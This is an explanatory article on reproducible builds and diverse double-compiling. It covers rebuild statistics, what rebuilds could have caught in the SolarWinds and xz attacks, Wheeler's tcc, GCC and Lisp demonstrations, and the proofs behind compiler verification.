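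A count of the rebuilders that reproduced a package can overstate the number of independent checks. In *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released*, the developer kpcyrd (2026) hesitated to show users this count, and gave an example in which two of the addresses that the user had listed belonged to the same service, so a score of two would represent only one operator. Two operators are also less independent if they rent machines from the same company or install the same disk image.

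Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the project's software now blocks new packages from entering the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, but Levsen wants to consider a target of zero such packages for the release after next. He thinks getting to 100% is now a political decision rather than a technical one.

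### How much software passes

Published reproducibility percentages measure two different things. In a stress test, testers build a package twice under varied conditions and compare the two results. In a verification rebuild, someone tries to recreate the file that the distributor shipped. ArchWiki's *Reproducible builds* makes the same distinction for Arch. Gevers thinks verification is the test that matters to users, because it concerns the files on their machines, though he acknowledges that some people call it the easy test.

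Reproducible Builds runs the stress tests for Debian, and Levsen gives figures for the verification rebuilds. Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* and the status pages of NixOS, a version of Linux built with Nix, also compare rebuilds with official files. The Debian figures below are for amd64, the 64-bit processor type used in most PCs and servers. "Forky" is Debian's next release, and "trixie" is the current one.

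| Software | Kind of check | Date | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian forky | Stress test | October 2025 | 36,285 of 37,679 source packages (96.3%) |
| Debian forky | Verification rebuild | May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian trixie | Verification rebuild | May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Arch Linux | Verification rebuild | March 2025 | 12,716 of 14,743 packages (86.3%) |
| NixOS, GNOME desktop image | Verification rebuild | August 2026 | 1,327 of 1,334 components (99.48%) |
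| NixOS, minimal image | Verification rebuild | August 2026 | 2,551 of 2,641 components (96.59%) |

The stress-test figure includes 490 packages that failed to build. Among packages whose builds either matched or differed, 97.9% matched. The verification figures come from services run by the distributions or people close to them, so they show that a second machine produced the same bytes, but less often that someone unconnected to the distribution did.

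Averages hide weak spots that matter to an attacker. In Levsen's figures, only 82.7% of trixie's security updates for amd64 matched. Only 15 source packages were behind the failures, but people install security updates faster and with less thought than any other packages. Most mismatches are probably harmless differences in dates and paths. Levsen points out that backdoors might be among them, and nobody can tell without tracing each difference to its cause.

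Nix also provides the longest record. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% were identical, with the rate rising over the years. In a later report, they put the peak at 93%, in 2024. Precise records of the tools made old packages buildable from the start, but it took years of separate repairs to make builds identical at these rates.

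The Go compiler toolchain has been fully reproducible since version 1.21, released in 2023, and few other compilers come close. Go's developers made the build's output independent of both the host machine and the earlier Go compiler that starts the build. The Go project regularly rebuilds its published toolchains and posts the results.

Outside the Linux distributions the rates are much lower. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Reproducible Builds reported in July that two automatic rebuilding systems produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote rules that strip out differences they consider harmless, which let them establish equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. These rules make many more packages checkable,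 but an attacker can look for one that discards something important. The rate was lower still for Docker images, which bundle a program with the system files it needs. Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 public projects with build instructions for such images. Only 56% built, and of those only 2.7% were reproducible as they stood, or about 21% after changes to the build setup.

### What a rebuild would have caught: SolarWinds and xz

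Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work, and not everyone thinks it is worthwhile. The blog post *Reproducible Builds* (2024) argues that reproducible builds do nothing for the security of a supply chain and take a lot of time, energy and resources. Two well-known attacks show that this argument is only partly right.

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing networks. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the company's build system and installed a program that watched for Orion builds. When one began, the program replaced a source file with an altered copy, then restored the original after compilation. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, which about 18,000 customers downloaded. The source code that SolarWinds developers kept and reviewed contained no backdoor, and the signature was genuine.

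A rebuild from that source on a clean machine would have given a file without the backdoor, and the hashes would have differed. Cannon cites SolarWinds for this reason. But the check depends on conditions that did not hold. Orion's source was private, so only SolarWinds or an auditor with access could have rebuilt it. The build would also have needed to be reproducible already, or staff would have seen a mismatch every time and learned to ignore it. And the second machine would have needed to be out of the attackers' reach. A company can arrange such a check for itself. Bastin and Galowicz, whose paper appears in the June report of Reproducible Builds, describe how the DevGuard project builds its images on GitHub's service and again on a German government platform, then compares the hashes.

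The attack on xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, entered at an earlier point. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about three years gaining trust within the project and became a maintainer. In early 2024 this person published two versions with a backdoor that let its author run commands on affected machines through the remote-login service SSH. Andres Freund, a developer of the database Postgres, discovered the backdoor that March after noticing that logins had become slightly slow. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) attributes the discovery to Freund's diligence and perhaps some luck.

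The backdoor had two parts. The machine code was hidden in what looked like compressed test files in the public Git repository. The script that extracted this code and put it into the library during a build was only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source that distributions download. Anybody who compared the archive with the repository could have found the script, but release archives routinely contain many generated files that the repository lacks. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) calls auditing such differences hard and boring, and says the time would be better spent on the source in version control.

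An ordinary verification rebuild would have missed the attack. Rebuilders would have downloaded the same release archive as Debian, run the same script, obtained the same compromised library and reported a match. The critic is right about this case to the extent that the library corresponded to the source the distributor had named, and that source was malicious.

A different comparison could have caught the XZ backdoor, though probably not on NixOS. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes building the package a second time from an independently obtained copy of the source and checking that the two results are identical. NixOS needs xz early on to unpack the source of other programs, so the second build has to wait until the basic tools exist. If the second copy came from the Git repository, it would lack the script that inserted the backdoor, and the library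 built from it would differ from a backdoored one. But the script acted only when it detected a Debian- or Red Hat-style package build, so on NixOS the two results would probably have matched. To catch the backdoor, the comparison would have had to use one of those builds. It would also have failed if Jia Tan had risked putting the script in the repository.

Reproducible builds did help after the discovery of the xz backdoor. The openSUSE distribution had used a compromised version of xz to unpack the source of GCC, so the backdoor might have altered the compiler. The developers showed that it had not by rebuilding GCC and getting the same bytes, without first having to work out everything the backdoor could do.

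### When every rebuilder has the same compiler

To get matching bytes, the Debian rebuilders install the same compiler version as the original build machine. But if that compiler contains Thompson's backdoor, each rebuilder installs the backdoor too, and building the compiler from clean source produces the same compromised compiler again. The rebuilders all publish the same hash, and `repro-threshold` lets the package through.

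More rebuilders do not help with this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three rebuilders has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being compromised, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least two of them are compromised, enough to approve a bad package under a two-of-three rule, is

```
3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³  ≈  0.0003
```

or about 3 in 10,000. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that all three use a compromised compiler, this common cause is more than three times as likely as the failure that the rule guards against. Adding a hundred more rebuilders with the same compiler would leave it at one in a thousand.

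Better build records do not remove the problem either. In another paper from the June report, Muto and Suzaki observe that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build undetected, and propose keeping tamper-evident evidence of the files that the original build used. According to the February report, Ron and Monperrus run the compiler in a way that produces a cryptographic proof that it processed the claimed source, so nobody has to repeat the build. Both methods can expose the use of a tool other than the stated one, but if the stated compiler is itself compromised, the evidence will show nothing wrong.

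Starting from older tools somewhat reduces the exposure to backdoors. *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (Engelen, 2025) describes how, in December 2025, Engelen used a NixOS system from 2020 to reproduce the new release's installation image, building nearly everything from source and hardly using the project's store of ready-made packages. A backdoor added to that store after 2020 would probably have shown up as a mismatch, but one already in the 2020 compiler could have copied itself into each newer version and reached the final image unnoticed. A few packages, notably Go, also came from executables that their developers had published. The build still depends on the tools at the start of the chain. People can shrink these to something small enough to read, or test them with a second, unrelated compiler by diverse double-compiling.

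## Running diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second, unrelated compiler to check a suspect one. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final executable with the suspect one, bit for bit. Neither compilation runs the suspect executable, so a backdoor inside it can't copy itself into the result.

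Henry Spencer described the idea in a short mailing-list post in November 1998, inspired by a textbook exercise for finding compiler defects. He never pursued it and eventually forgot it. In 1984 Steve Draper had suggested removing a backdoor by passing a compiler's source through a different compiler, then compiling it once more. Anyone who did this had to switch to the resulting compiler, and learned nothing about the one everybody else was using. Draper and several later writers missed that the final executable should be identical to the original if the original has no backdoor. Comparing the two lets an outsider check a compiler that other people already use.

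For years nobody seems to have tried diverse double-compiling. In 2004, when the subject came up on GCC's mailing list, one participant wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler named the technique and gave the first public demonstration in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a December 2005 conference paper. The paper covered only compilers that had been built by a compiler with the same source. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler extended the method to compilers built by one with different source, added formal proofs, and tested the method on a deliberately corrupted compiler and on GCC.

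### The procedure

The dissertation's notation extends the c(S, E) used so far for the result of compiling source S with executable E:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c_A | The compiler under test, an executable |
| s_A | The source code said to belong to c_A |
| c_P | The parent compiler, said to have produced c_A |
| s_P | The source code of the parent compiler |
| c_T | The trusted compiler |

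DDC then takes five steps.

1. Obtain c_A, s_A and s_P by a route that c_A could not have influenced. A compromised system might hand over a clean copy of its compiler, or hide part of the source. Wheeler suggests reading the files from a read-only disc or an inactive hard drive, and viewing the source on a separate system.
2. Run the regeneration check. Repeat the build that supposedly produced c_A, with the same options, libraries and settings, and confirm that the result is c_A.
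3. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler. The result is called stage1.
4. Compile s_A with stage1. The result is called stage2.
5. Compare stage2 with c_A, bit for bit, in a trusted environment, using a comparison program that c_A did not compile.

In symbols:

```
regeneration check:   c(s_A, c_P)                      should equal c_A
stage1            =   c(s_P, c_T)
stage2            =   c(s_A, stage1)                   should equal c_A
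                  =   c(s_A, c(s_P, c_T))
```

Wheeler compares the regeneration check to the control in an experiment. A corrupted compiler passes it as easily as a clean one, so a pass shows only that the investigator has the right inputs and that the build is repeatable. If she can't recreate c_A by the method that supposedly produced it, she can't expect to recreate it through the longer process of diverse double-compiling. Wheeler found that the check often fails in practice because organisations don't record enough about their builds.

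Many compilers are their own parents because their developers, like Go's, compile each new version twice. In that case s_P and s_A are the same, the regeneration check becomes c(s_A, c_A) = c_A, and there is only one source to review. The general form is needed when the parent is an older version, or when two compilers build each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

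An investigator who trusts c_T has two reasons not to use it for everything. First, c_T may be slow or expensive, and DDC only requires it to compile one program correctly. Second, she would then depend on c_T alone, as she used to depend on c_A. If she uses c_T as a check instead, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and she can choose c_T after the attack has taken place.

### A toy compiler, clean and backdoored

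Wheeler finds it especially hard to dispel the mistaken idea that DDC works only if two different compilers produce the same bytes. A toy compiler shows why stage1 should differ from the parent while stage2 should match c_A.

Suppose that the toy is its own parent and that its source, s, contains these two lines:

```
rule:   to translate "times 4", output SHIFT 2
room:   set aside (number of lines) times 4 bytes
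```

The rule determines how the compiler translates the programs it is given. The second line is a calculation the compiler performs for itself while it runs. Since this line also contains "times 4", the instruction used for it depends on which compiler built the executable. The trusted compiler c_T has a different rule and translates "times 4" as MULTIPLY 4. Both translations are correct, since SHIFT 2 also multiplies by four.

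| Executable | What it outputs for "times 4" | The instruction in its own "room" calculation |
|---|---|---|
| c_A, if honest | SHIFT 2 | SHIFT 2 |
| stage1 = c(s, c_T) | SHIFT 2 | MULTIPLY 4 |
| stage2 = c(s, stage1) | SHIFT 2 | SHIFT 2 |

Because c_T built stage1, stage1 uses MULTIPLY 4 for the room calculation, and its bytes differ from those of c_A. But stage1 takes its rule from s, so when it compiles s, it outputs SHIFT 2 for the room calculation, as the honest parent did. The result is identical to c_A.

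The same reasoning applies to real compilers. The source determines what an executable does, and the compiler that built it determines which instructions it uses. Since stage1 and an honest parent come from the same source, they should produce the same output from the same input, even if they run on different processors. In an example from the 2005 paper, s_A is the source code of a compiler for x86 processors, and c_T produces code for the older 68K family. Stage1 then runs only on a 68K machine, but it outputs x86 code, and stage2 should still match c_A.

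Now suppose that c_A contains Thompson's two hidden tests. The table lists each executable's rule, its room instruction and any hidden tests.

| Step | Clean c_A | Backdoored c_A |
|---|---|---|
| c_A | SHIFT 2, SHIFT 2 | SHIFT 2, SHIFT 2, hidden tests |
| Regeneration, c(s, c_A) | Identical to c_A: pass | Identical to c_A, with the hidden tests: pass |
| stage1 | SHIFT 2, MULTIPLY 4 | SHIFT 2, MULTIPLY 4 |
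| stage2 | SHIFT 2, SHIFT 2 | SHIFT 2, SHIFT 2 |
| Compare stage2 with c_A | Match | Mismatch: only c_A has the hidden tests |

Stage1 and stage2 depend only on c_T and s, so they are the same in both runs. The last comparison distinguishes the two compilers, which the regeneration check does not do. The procedure also gives the investigator an honest executable of the same version to compare with the suspect one.

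The 2005 paper has a misprint in exactly this comparison. It writes A for c_A and T for c_T, and at the end of its fourth section it requires three things to be identical: c(s_A, c(s_A, T)), A and c(s_A, T). The last of these is stage1, so anyone who followed the instruction literally would reject practically every sound compiler. On his page Wheeler, who credits Ulf Dittmer with noticing the error, corrects it to c(s_A, A), the result of the regeneration check. The right condition is therefore

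```
c(s_A, c(s_A, T))  =  A  =  c(s_A, A)
```

A smaller error in the dissertation is that the text places the DDC process on the right of a diagram that shows it on the left. Wheeler (2019) corrects this in *Dissertation Errata* and also withdraws his statement that nobody ever detected Thompson's backdoor.

### The small C compiler tcc

For the first demonstration, Wheeler chose Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler (tcc). He used GCC to build tcc 0.9.20, then built versions 0.9.21 and 0.9.22 in order, each time having the new compiler compile itself. The last executable served as c_A. Wheeler then imagined a user who had only this executable and its source, and asked whether DDC would reproduce the executable.

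Each compilation step meant compiling both tcc and its library of ready-made routines, because tcc copies parts of that library into the programs it compiles. The library's archive format records the time of compilation, so Wheeler compared the compiled routines before they went into the archive. The regeneration check succeeded, but stage2 didn't match c_A. After much effort, he traced the differences to two faults in tcc.

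The first concerned how tcc stores small numbers inside x86 instructions. A number from −128 to 127 fits in one byte, and other numbers take four. To see whether a number fits, tcc cuts it down to its last byte, widens that byte to four bytes again, and checks whether the original number has come back. For example, −36 is `ffffffdc` in base sixteen, and its last byte is `dc`. Widening a negative number correctly means filling the new places with `f`, an operation called sign extension, which gives `ffffffdc` again. But tcc 0.9.22 mistranslated this operation when it compiled its own source, and the widened number came out as `000000dc`. A copy of tcc that tcc had compiled therefore decided that −36 didn't fit, and used the longer instruction:

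```
from a tcc that GCC compiled:   2b 4d dc
from a tcc that tcc compiled:   2b 8d dc ff ff ff
```

Both instructions subtract the same stored value, so the programs worked and the fault was easy to overlook. It was listed in tcc's file of known problems, but Wheeler found the entry only after tracking down the cause himself.

The other fault came from two uninitialised bytes. For one type of number, tcc sets aside 12 bytes but uses only 10, and its source never gave the other two a value. When compiled by GCC, tcc stored the constant 0.0 as eleven zero bytes followed by `c9`, but when compiled by tcc, it stored twelve zero bytes. Programs ignore the two extra bytes, but a bit-for-bit comparison includes them.

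Wheeler avoided both faults by changing the source slightly. He stored the widened number in a variable first, which made tcc extend it properly, and he replaced 0.0 with a variable minus itself. After that, stage2 and c_A were identical, and so were the two copies of the library. To reach the original version 0.9.22, he treated the patched compiler as its ancestor, read the few lines that differed, and recompiled until the output stopped changing.

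GCC had compiled the first tcc in the line and was also the trusted compiler in the test. If GCC had contained a backdoor aimed at tcc, it could have put the same hidden code into both executables, and they would still have matched. The test therefore shows that DDC is feasible on a real compiler and can find unintentional bugs, but it provides little evidence of how much protection a different second compiler gives.

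### A compiler known to be corrupt

A member of Wheeler's doctoral committee asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one malicious, and translated them into Common Lisp, a more widely used dialect.

The two compilers produced the same code for a function that calculates factorials. Each also reproduced itself exactly when given the correct compiler's source, so both passed the regeneration check. They differed on a login function that only returned the words "This is the CORRECT login". The corrupted compiler made it return "This is the INCORRECT login" instead.

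With GNU Clisp, an existing implementation of Common Lisp, as c_T, stage2 was identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. A listing of the differences showed that eight lines of the DDC result had become 277 in the corrupted executable. The additions included functions named `LOGIN-SOURCE` and `COMPILER-SOURCE`, and code that compared the compiler's input with each of them. There is no legitimate reason for a compiler to check for the login program, so the added code was obviously malicious.

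The additions also include a version of Thompson's self-reproducing program. The corrupted compiler stores its own source, with the number 2000 marking where the stored copy would have to appear again. When it needs a new copy of itself, it replaces that number with the stored copy. It calculates 2000 as 1999 + 1 so that the substitution doesn't overwrite the number it searches for.

This is the only one of Wheeler's demonstrations that shows DDC catching an attack. The attacker had not tried to disguise the code, and the names in the executable made its purpose obvious. Disguise would have made the difference harder to interpret, but the comparison would still have found it.

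### GCC

Wheeler then tested the method on GCC, a large compiler in everyday use. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to recreate the GCC executable that came with Fedora, a widely used version of Linux. They failed, even with help from a developer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because nobody had recorded enough about how the executable was built. Wheeler therefore built a new GCC executable for the test, using Fedora's GCC to start the process.

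For c_T he chose version 11.0 of icc, Intel's C compiler. It was a proprietary product from a separate company, and it supported many of GCC's extensions to the C language. Finding a version of GCC to test was harder. The icc compiler rejected the source of GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2, and Fedora's own GCC 4.3 could not compile GCC 3.1.1. Both compilers could compile GCC 3.0.4.

Three problems remained:

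- The build copied the full path of its working directory, `/home/dwheeler/thesis/work`, into the finished executable. Wheeler had to use the same path for the DDC run.
- The build scripts used an old form of the `tail` command that newer systems no longer accepted. Setting an environment variable restored the old behaviour.
- A library called libiberty was not rebuilt when it should have been, and this took the longest to find.

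GCC's build did not recompile libiberty in every round, although its documentation said that the threefold build covered every component. Because the compiled library was newer than its source, the build tool treated it as up to date and copied it into the next round. The finished GCC therefore mixed code from different compilers. Its libiberty came from Fedora's GCC in c_A and from icc in the DDC result, so the two could not match. Another part of the documentation did mention that libiberty was built only twice, but the importance of this wasn't obvious until Wheeler had found the cause. He changed both builds to force the library to be recompiled.

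All seven files that make up the C compiler then matched bit for bit, nearly 7.9 million bytes in total. The second compiler was far more independent here than in the tcc test, since Intel could hardly have used GCC's source in a proprietary product without infringing its licence. But Wheeler had made c_A himself for the test, so the match did not verify any copy of GCC that other people were running.

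He also left the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system outside the test. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a build tool other than the compiler can carry a self-copying backdoor. c_A therefore has to include every build tool the investigator wants to check. DDC allows this, but she then needs the source code for all these tools and has to rebuild them in the right order.

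### Tracing a mismatch

In the tcc and GCC tests, honest faults caused the first mismatches. An investigator should therefore expect an innocent explanation, while remembering that an attacker would like her to settle for one. The point at which the trouble appears narrows down the cause:

| What happens | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same compiler gives different output on two identical runs | Timestamps, random seeds or memory addresses get into the output | Fix the date and the seed, or compare the files before the step that adds them |
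| The regeneration check fails | A wrong tool version, option or directory, or a program that altered the file after the build | Recover the original settings, and take c_A from the original package |
| c_T rejects the source, or the build stops | Nonstandard language features, or scripts written for older tools | Adjust the settings, or convert the source first and treat the conversion as part of c_T |
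| Regeneration succeeds and stage2 differs, but further rounds of compilation remove the difference | An honest mistranslation in c_A's ancestry, or values that the source leaves undefined | Correct the fault and start again |
| The difference survives further rounds | A component left over from the starting compiler, a setting that differs between the two sides, the wrong source, or hidden code in c_A | Trace the differing bytes to the source |

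Two common Linux tools can make these steps give misleading results. `prelink` rewrites installed programs to make them start faster, so the investigator should copy c_A before `prelink` runs. `ccache` saves earlier compilations and reuses them. If it fails to distinguish one compiler from another, it will supply the wrong compiler's output. Wheeler removed `ccache` from his machine before the GCC test.

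The further rounds in the table are a useful test for compilers that are their own parents. The investigator uses stage2 to compile s_A again, then uses that result, and continues until the output stops changing:

```
stage3 = c(s_A, stage2)
stage4 = c(s_A, stage3)
```

If one of these executables equals c_A, she has recreated c_A from its source without running it, and the earlier difference was left over from c_T or an unintentional bug. A backdoor that exists only in c_A cannot appear in these executables, however many rounds she runs. But a persistent difference doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a leftover library like libiberty would also cause one.

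Undefined behaviour in the source is a frequent cause, and the regeneration check tends to miss it because one compiler usually resolves it the same way each time. The developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp found many examples when they tried to make their compiler come out the same whichever Lisp system built it. Wheeler's page relays a list from one of the developers, Christophe Rhodes. For example, Lisp systems may return the members of a set in any order and may sort equal items differently. They also differ in the largest integer that fits in a machine word, and in whether they print a quoted name as `'FOO` or `(QUOTE FOO)`. Rhodes was looking for obscure bugs, but each repair also makes DDC easier to run.

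To find the cause, the investigator should compare the smallest pieces possible, such as single compiled files before linking. She can then disassemble the bytes that differ and look for the source lines that explain them. In the tcc case, this process traced three extra bytes in an instruction to a single comparison in the source. Code that no source line explains, as in the Lisp case, is more serious.

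This work is much easier now than it was in 2009. Wheeler writes that he wishes he had had `diffoscope` then. AI agents that read machine code can do much of the rest. This task suits them better than searching a whole executable for a backdoor, because they have an uncompromised copy, the source, and a list of the places where the two executables differ.

### Later runs

In a 2018 thesis at the University of Oslo, Yrjan Skrimstad planted a self-copying backdoor in the Go compiler and detected it with a version of DDC that starts from three compilers instead of two. With two, a mismatch between the results doesn't show which compiler is corrupt. If a third result matches one of them, the compiler behind the other is suspect.

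In 2019, developers rebuilt GNU Mes, a small C compiler, with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler (2020), in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, accepted this as a case of DDC. In a 2023 master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, listed on Wheeler's page, Niklas Rosencrantz applied DDC to cryptocurrency software. He built a trusting-trust attack for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin, then demonstrated DDC as the defence.

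The most thorough later run concerns OCaml, a programming language whose compiler is written in OCaml. Its developers ship the source together with a ready-made executable that performs the first compilation. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022), in *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, checked the executable for version 4.07, released in 2018. Rather than look for an existing second compiler, they wrote their own implementation, called Camlboot, which has two layers:

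- An interpreter for most of OCaml, which carries out a program's source directly without first turning it into an executable. It is written in a small subset of OCaml.
- A compiler for that subset, written in the language Scheme.

The interpreter can run the source of the official compiler, which then compiles itself without using the official executable. OCaml's build also depends on a program that generates the code for splitting source text into words. That program can't be built without its own output, so Courant and colleagues had to write the missing piece by hand.

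Camlboot is extremely slow. In one measured build, the normal compiler was 27,500 times faster than the interpreted one. But the whole process takes less than four hours on a developer's machine, compared with under two minutes for an ordinary build, and it only has to run once for each version checked. The final design took about two person-months to write.

The final executable was bit-for-bit identical to the one obtained from the official executable. This result matters more to users than the GCC match did, because the OCaml developers had distributed the executable under test and people had been building their compilers with it. It also shows that a language with no convenient second compiler can still be checked with DDC with moderate effort. OCaml's design made the work easier, because a program's behaviour doesn't depend on the types of its data, so Courant and colleagues could leave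 out the type checker.

Rust may have passed a similar test. John Hodge's compiler mrustc, written in C++, can compile an older version of the official Rust compiler, which then builds the later versions one by one. A participant in *Pre-PEP*, a forum discussion about using Rust in the main implementation of Python, says this produces an official compiler identical to the one built from the original line of compilers. A forum comment is much weaker evidence than a documented run such as Camlboot's, which others can repeat from a published recipe.

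DDC has not become a routine part of software distribution. In a November 2023 post titled *diverse double-compilation*, Monperrus (2023) asked the Reproducible Builds mailing list for a ready-to-use way to run DDC on GCC. Štikonas (2023) replied that people who can build their compilers up from a tiny executable hardly need DDC. In his view, a compiler built that way can be trusted, and so can any compiler it builds, so the second compilation would establish nothing new.

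## What a matching result proves

Whether Štikonas is right that a second compilation would establish nothing new depends on what a match can establish. Wheeler addresses that question in his dissertation with three formal proofs. He had planned only one, showing that a matching compiler corresponds to its source. While working on it, he realized that he also had to show that an honest compiler will match, since otherwise the test might never succeed.

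The proofs are in first-order logic, a standard formal language for reasoning. A program called prover9 derived them from Wheeler's assumptions, and a separate program, ivy, checked every step. A third program showed that the assumptions don't contradict one another, which matters because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. An investigator has little reason to doubt the reasoning, so she mainly has to check whether the assumptions hold in her case.

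### From a match to correspondence

Write accurate(E, S) when the compiler executable E translates the source S accurately, and corresponds(E, S) when the executable E does exactly what S specifies. Wheeler's full versions also keep track of languages, machines and chance effects such as random numbers. Without those details, proof 1 rests on three assumptions and the definitions of stage1 and stage2:

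```
(1)  accurate(c_T, s_P)
(2)  if accurate(E, s_P), then accurate(c(s_P, E), s_A)     for every E
(3)  if accurate(E, S),   then corresponds(c(S, E), S)      for every E and S
```

Assumption 1 is that the trusted compiler translates the parent's source accurately. Assumption 2 is that the parent's source describes a compiler which, if accurately built, translates s_A accurately. Assumption 3 practically defines correspondence: an accurate translation corresponds to its source. The proof is then short:

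```
stage1 = c(s_P, c_T),       so accurate(stage1, s_A)         by 1 and 2
stage2 = c(s_A, stage1),    so corresponds(stage2, s_A)      by 3
if stage2 = c_A,            then corresponds(c_A, s_A)
```

The last step works because identical executables behave identically in the same environment. The proof makes no assumption about where c_A came from. Even if its ancestors were malicious or corrupted their output at random, a match would still show that c_A corresponds to s_A.

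An executable can correspond to s_A and still fail to match, for example because someone added unused data to the end of the file or built it with a different sound compiler. If uncorrupted compilers often failed for such reasons, the test would be of little use.

### Why an honest compiler should match

Proof 2 shows that, under normal conditions, c_A and stage2 are always equal. It keeps assumptions 1 and 3, drops assumption 2, and adds three more (the last condenses two of Wheeler's):

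```
(4)  c_A = c(s_A, c_P)
(5)  corresponds(c_P, s_P)
(6)  all executables that correspond to s_P give the same output when they compile s_A
```

The parent c_P corresponds to s_P by assumption 5, and stage1 corresponds to s_P by assumptions 1 and 3. The two compilers therefore produce the same output when they compile s_A, by assumption 6. The parent produces c_A and stage1 produces stage2, so c_A equals stage2.

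Assumption 6 requires the parent's source to be deterministic, giving the same output on every run, and portable, relying only on what its language guarantees. Wheeler illustrates portability with a C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. If the input is 5, the program prints 6 whichever sound compiler built it, but if the input is 2,147,483,648, the result may depend on the compiler, because the C standard guarantees only that this type of integer can hold 16-bit values. The parent's source may contain such unportable code, as long as it doesn't affect the output when the parent compiles s_A.

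Proof 2 doesn't need assumption 2, so s_P doesn't have to describe a good compiler. If a bug in s_P causes s_A to be compiled incorrectly, the same error appears in both c_A and stage2, so they still match.

A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption of proof 2 is false, but it doesn't show which. If someone replaced c_A with a corrupted file, assumption 4 is false. In the tcc test, the uninitialised bytes violated assumption 6. The security writer Bruce Schneier overstated this point in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), where he wrote that if the two results differ, the compiler under test is infected.

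Proof 3 supports assumption 5. Another compiler, the grandparent c_GP, has usually built the parent. If it translated s_P accurately, then by assumption 3 the parent corresponds to its source:

```
c_P = c(s_P, c_GP)  and  accurate(c_GP, s_P),    so corresponds(c_P, s_P)
```

Wheeler kept this proof separate because some parents have no grandparent, for example when a person translated the source into machine code by hand. A grandparent can also be inaccurate. An earlier tcc with the sign-extension fault mistranslated s_P, so the parent did not correspond to its source and a match was no longer guaranteed.

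### Equality and equivalence

Two executables are equal if they have the same contents, and equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Equivalence seems closer to what a user cares about, but no program can decide it in every case. Wheeler takes the argument from a 1984 paper by Cohen. Suppose that a program D could always decide whether two executables are equivalent. Somebody could then write these two:

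```
E1:  if D(E1, E2) answers "equivalent", print 1; otherwise print 0
E2:  if D(E1, E2) answers "equivalent", print 2; otherwise print 0
```

If D answers "equivalent", the programs print different numbers. If D answers "different", both print 0. D is wrong either way.

Equality is easy to decide, since a simple program can compare two files byte by byte. Wheeler also requires a match in any metadata that affects how the file runs, such as permission to execute it, but the date it was saved usually doesn't matter. The test rejects even harmless differences, such as an added instruction that does nothing. This is tolerable because, by Proof 2, an honest compiler with a repeatable build should still pass. Wheeler allows looser comparisons when a file format contains unavoidable timestamps, but warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary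 may have put it there.

### The narrow sense of "trusted"

Wheeler calls a compiler trusted when there is justified confidence that it has no triggers or payloads that would affect the result of DDC. By this definition, c_T can have many bugs, and can even put backdoors into login programs and new copies of itself, provided that it translates s_P accurately. It only has to support the language features that s_P uses.

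The investigator must also trust, in the same way, the machines and operating systems that run the two compilations. Wheeler counts the investigator's preparations as part of c_T. If she edits the build instructions to call c_T instead of the original compiler, her edits must not introduce anything that changes the result. A faulty memory chip could also make assumption 1 false, so Wheeler suggests testing the memory first.

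Proof 1 requires c_T to be accurate on s_P, but a match is informative even if an investigator knows only that at least one of the two compilers is sound, meaning that c_T translates s_P accurately or c_A corresponds to s_A. In the first case proof 1 applies, and in the second its conclusion is already true. Provided that assumption 2 holds, a match can therefore be misleading only if c_A is corrupted and the DDC process went wrong in exactly the way needed to reproduce that corruption. As Schneier noted, one of the compilers must still be trustworthy, but the investigator doesn't have to know beforehand which one.

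### What a match leaves open

A match doesn't show that the source is harmless. Somebody still has to read it, and an attacker may have written it to mislead readers. Programmers have held contests in writing malicious code that looks innocent. Wheeler suggests automatically reformatting the source before review, which exposes tricks such as indenting a line until it runs off the screen. He also suggests using tools that flag easily confused symbols. He points out that a self-copying backdoor takes some subtle programming, so it is harder to pass off as a slip than a single wrong symbol.

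A match also doesn't show that the compiler is correct. The source of tcc 0.9.22 implemented sign extension wrongly. Wheeler notes that if the grandparent had translated that source accurately, DDC would have correctly reported a match, because the executable would have had the same bug as its source.

The result also applies only to the file that the investigator tested. Someone else may have a corrupted file with the same name and version number. Wheeler proposes publishing hashes of the executable and the source with the result, so that others can check their own copies. He suggests that widely trusted organisations could do this for important compilers, including proprietary ones, although users who can't read the source gain much less from knowing that the executable corresponds to it. Even if the file is clean, a compromised operating system could alter the compiler as it runs. To catch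 this, the investigator has to include the relevant parts of the operating system in c_A.

### Pop-up attacks

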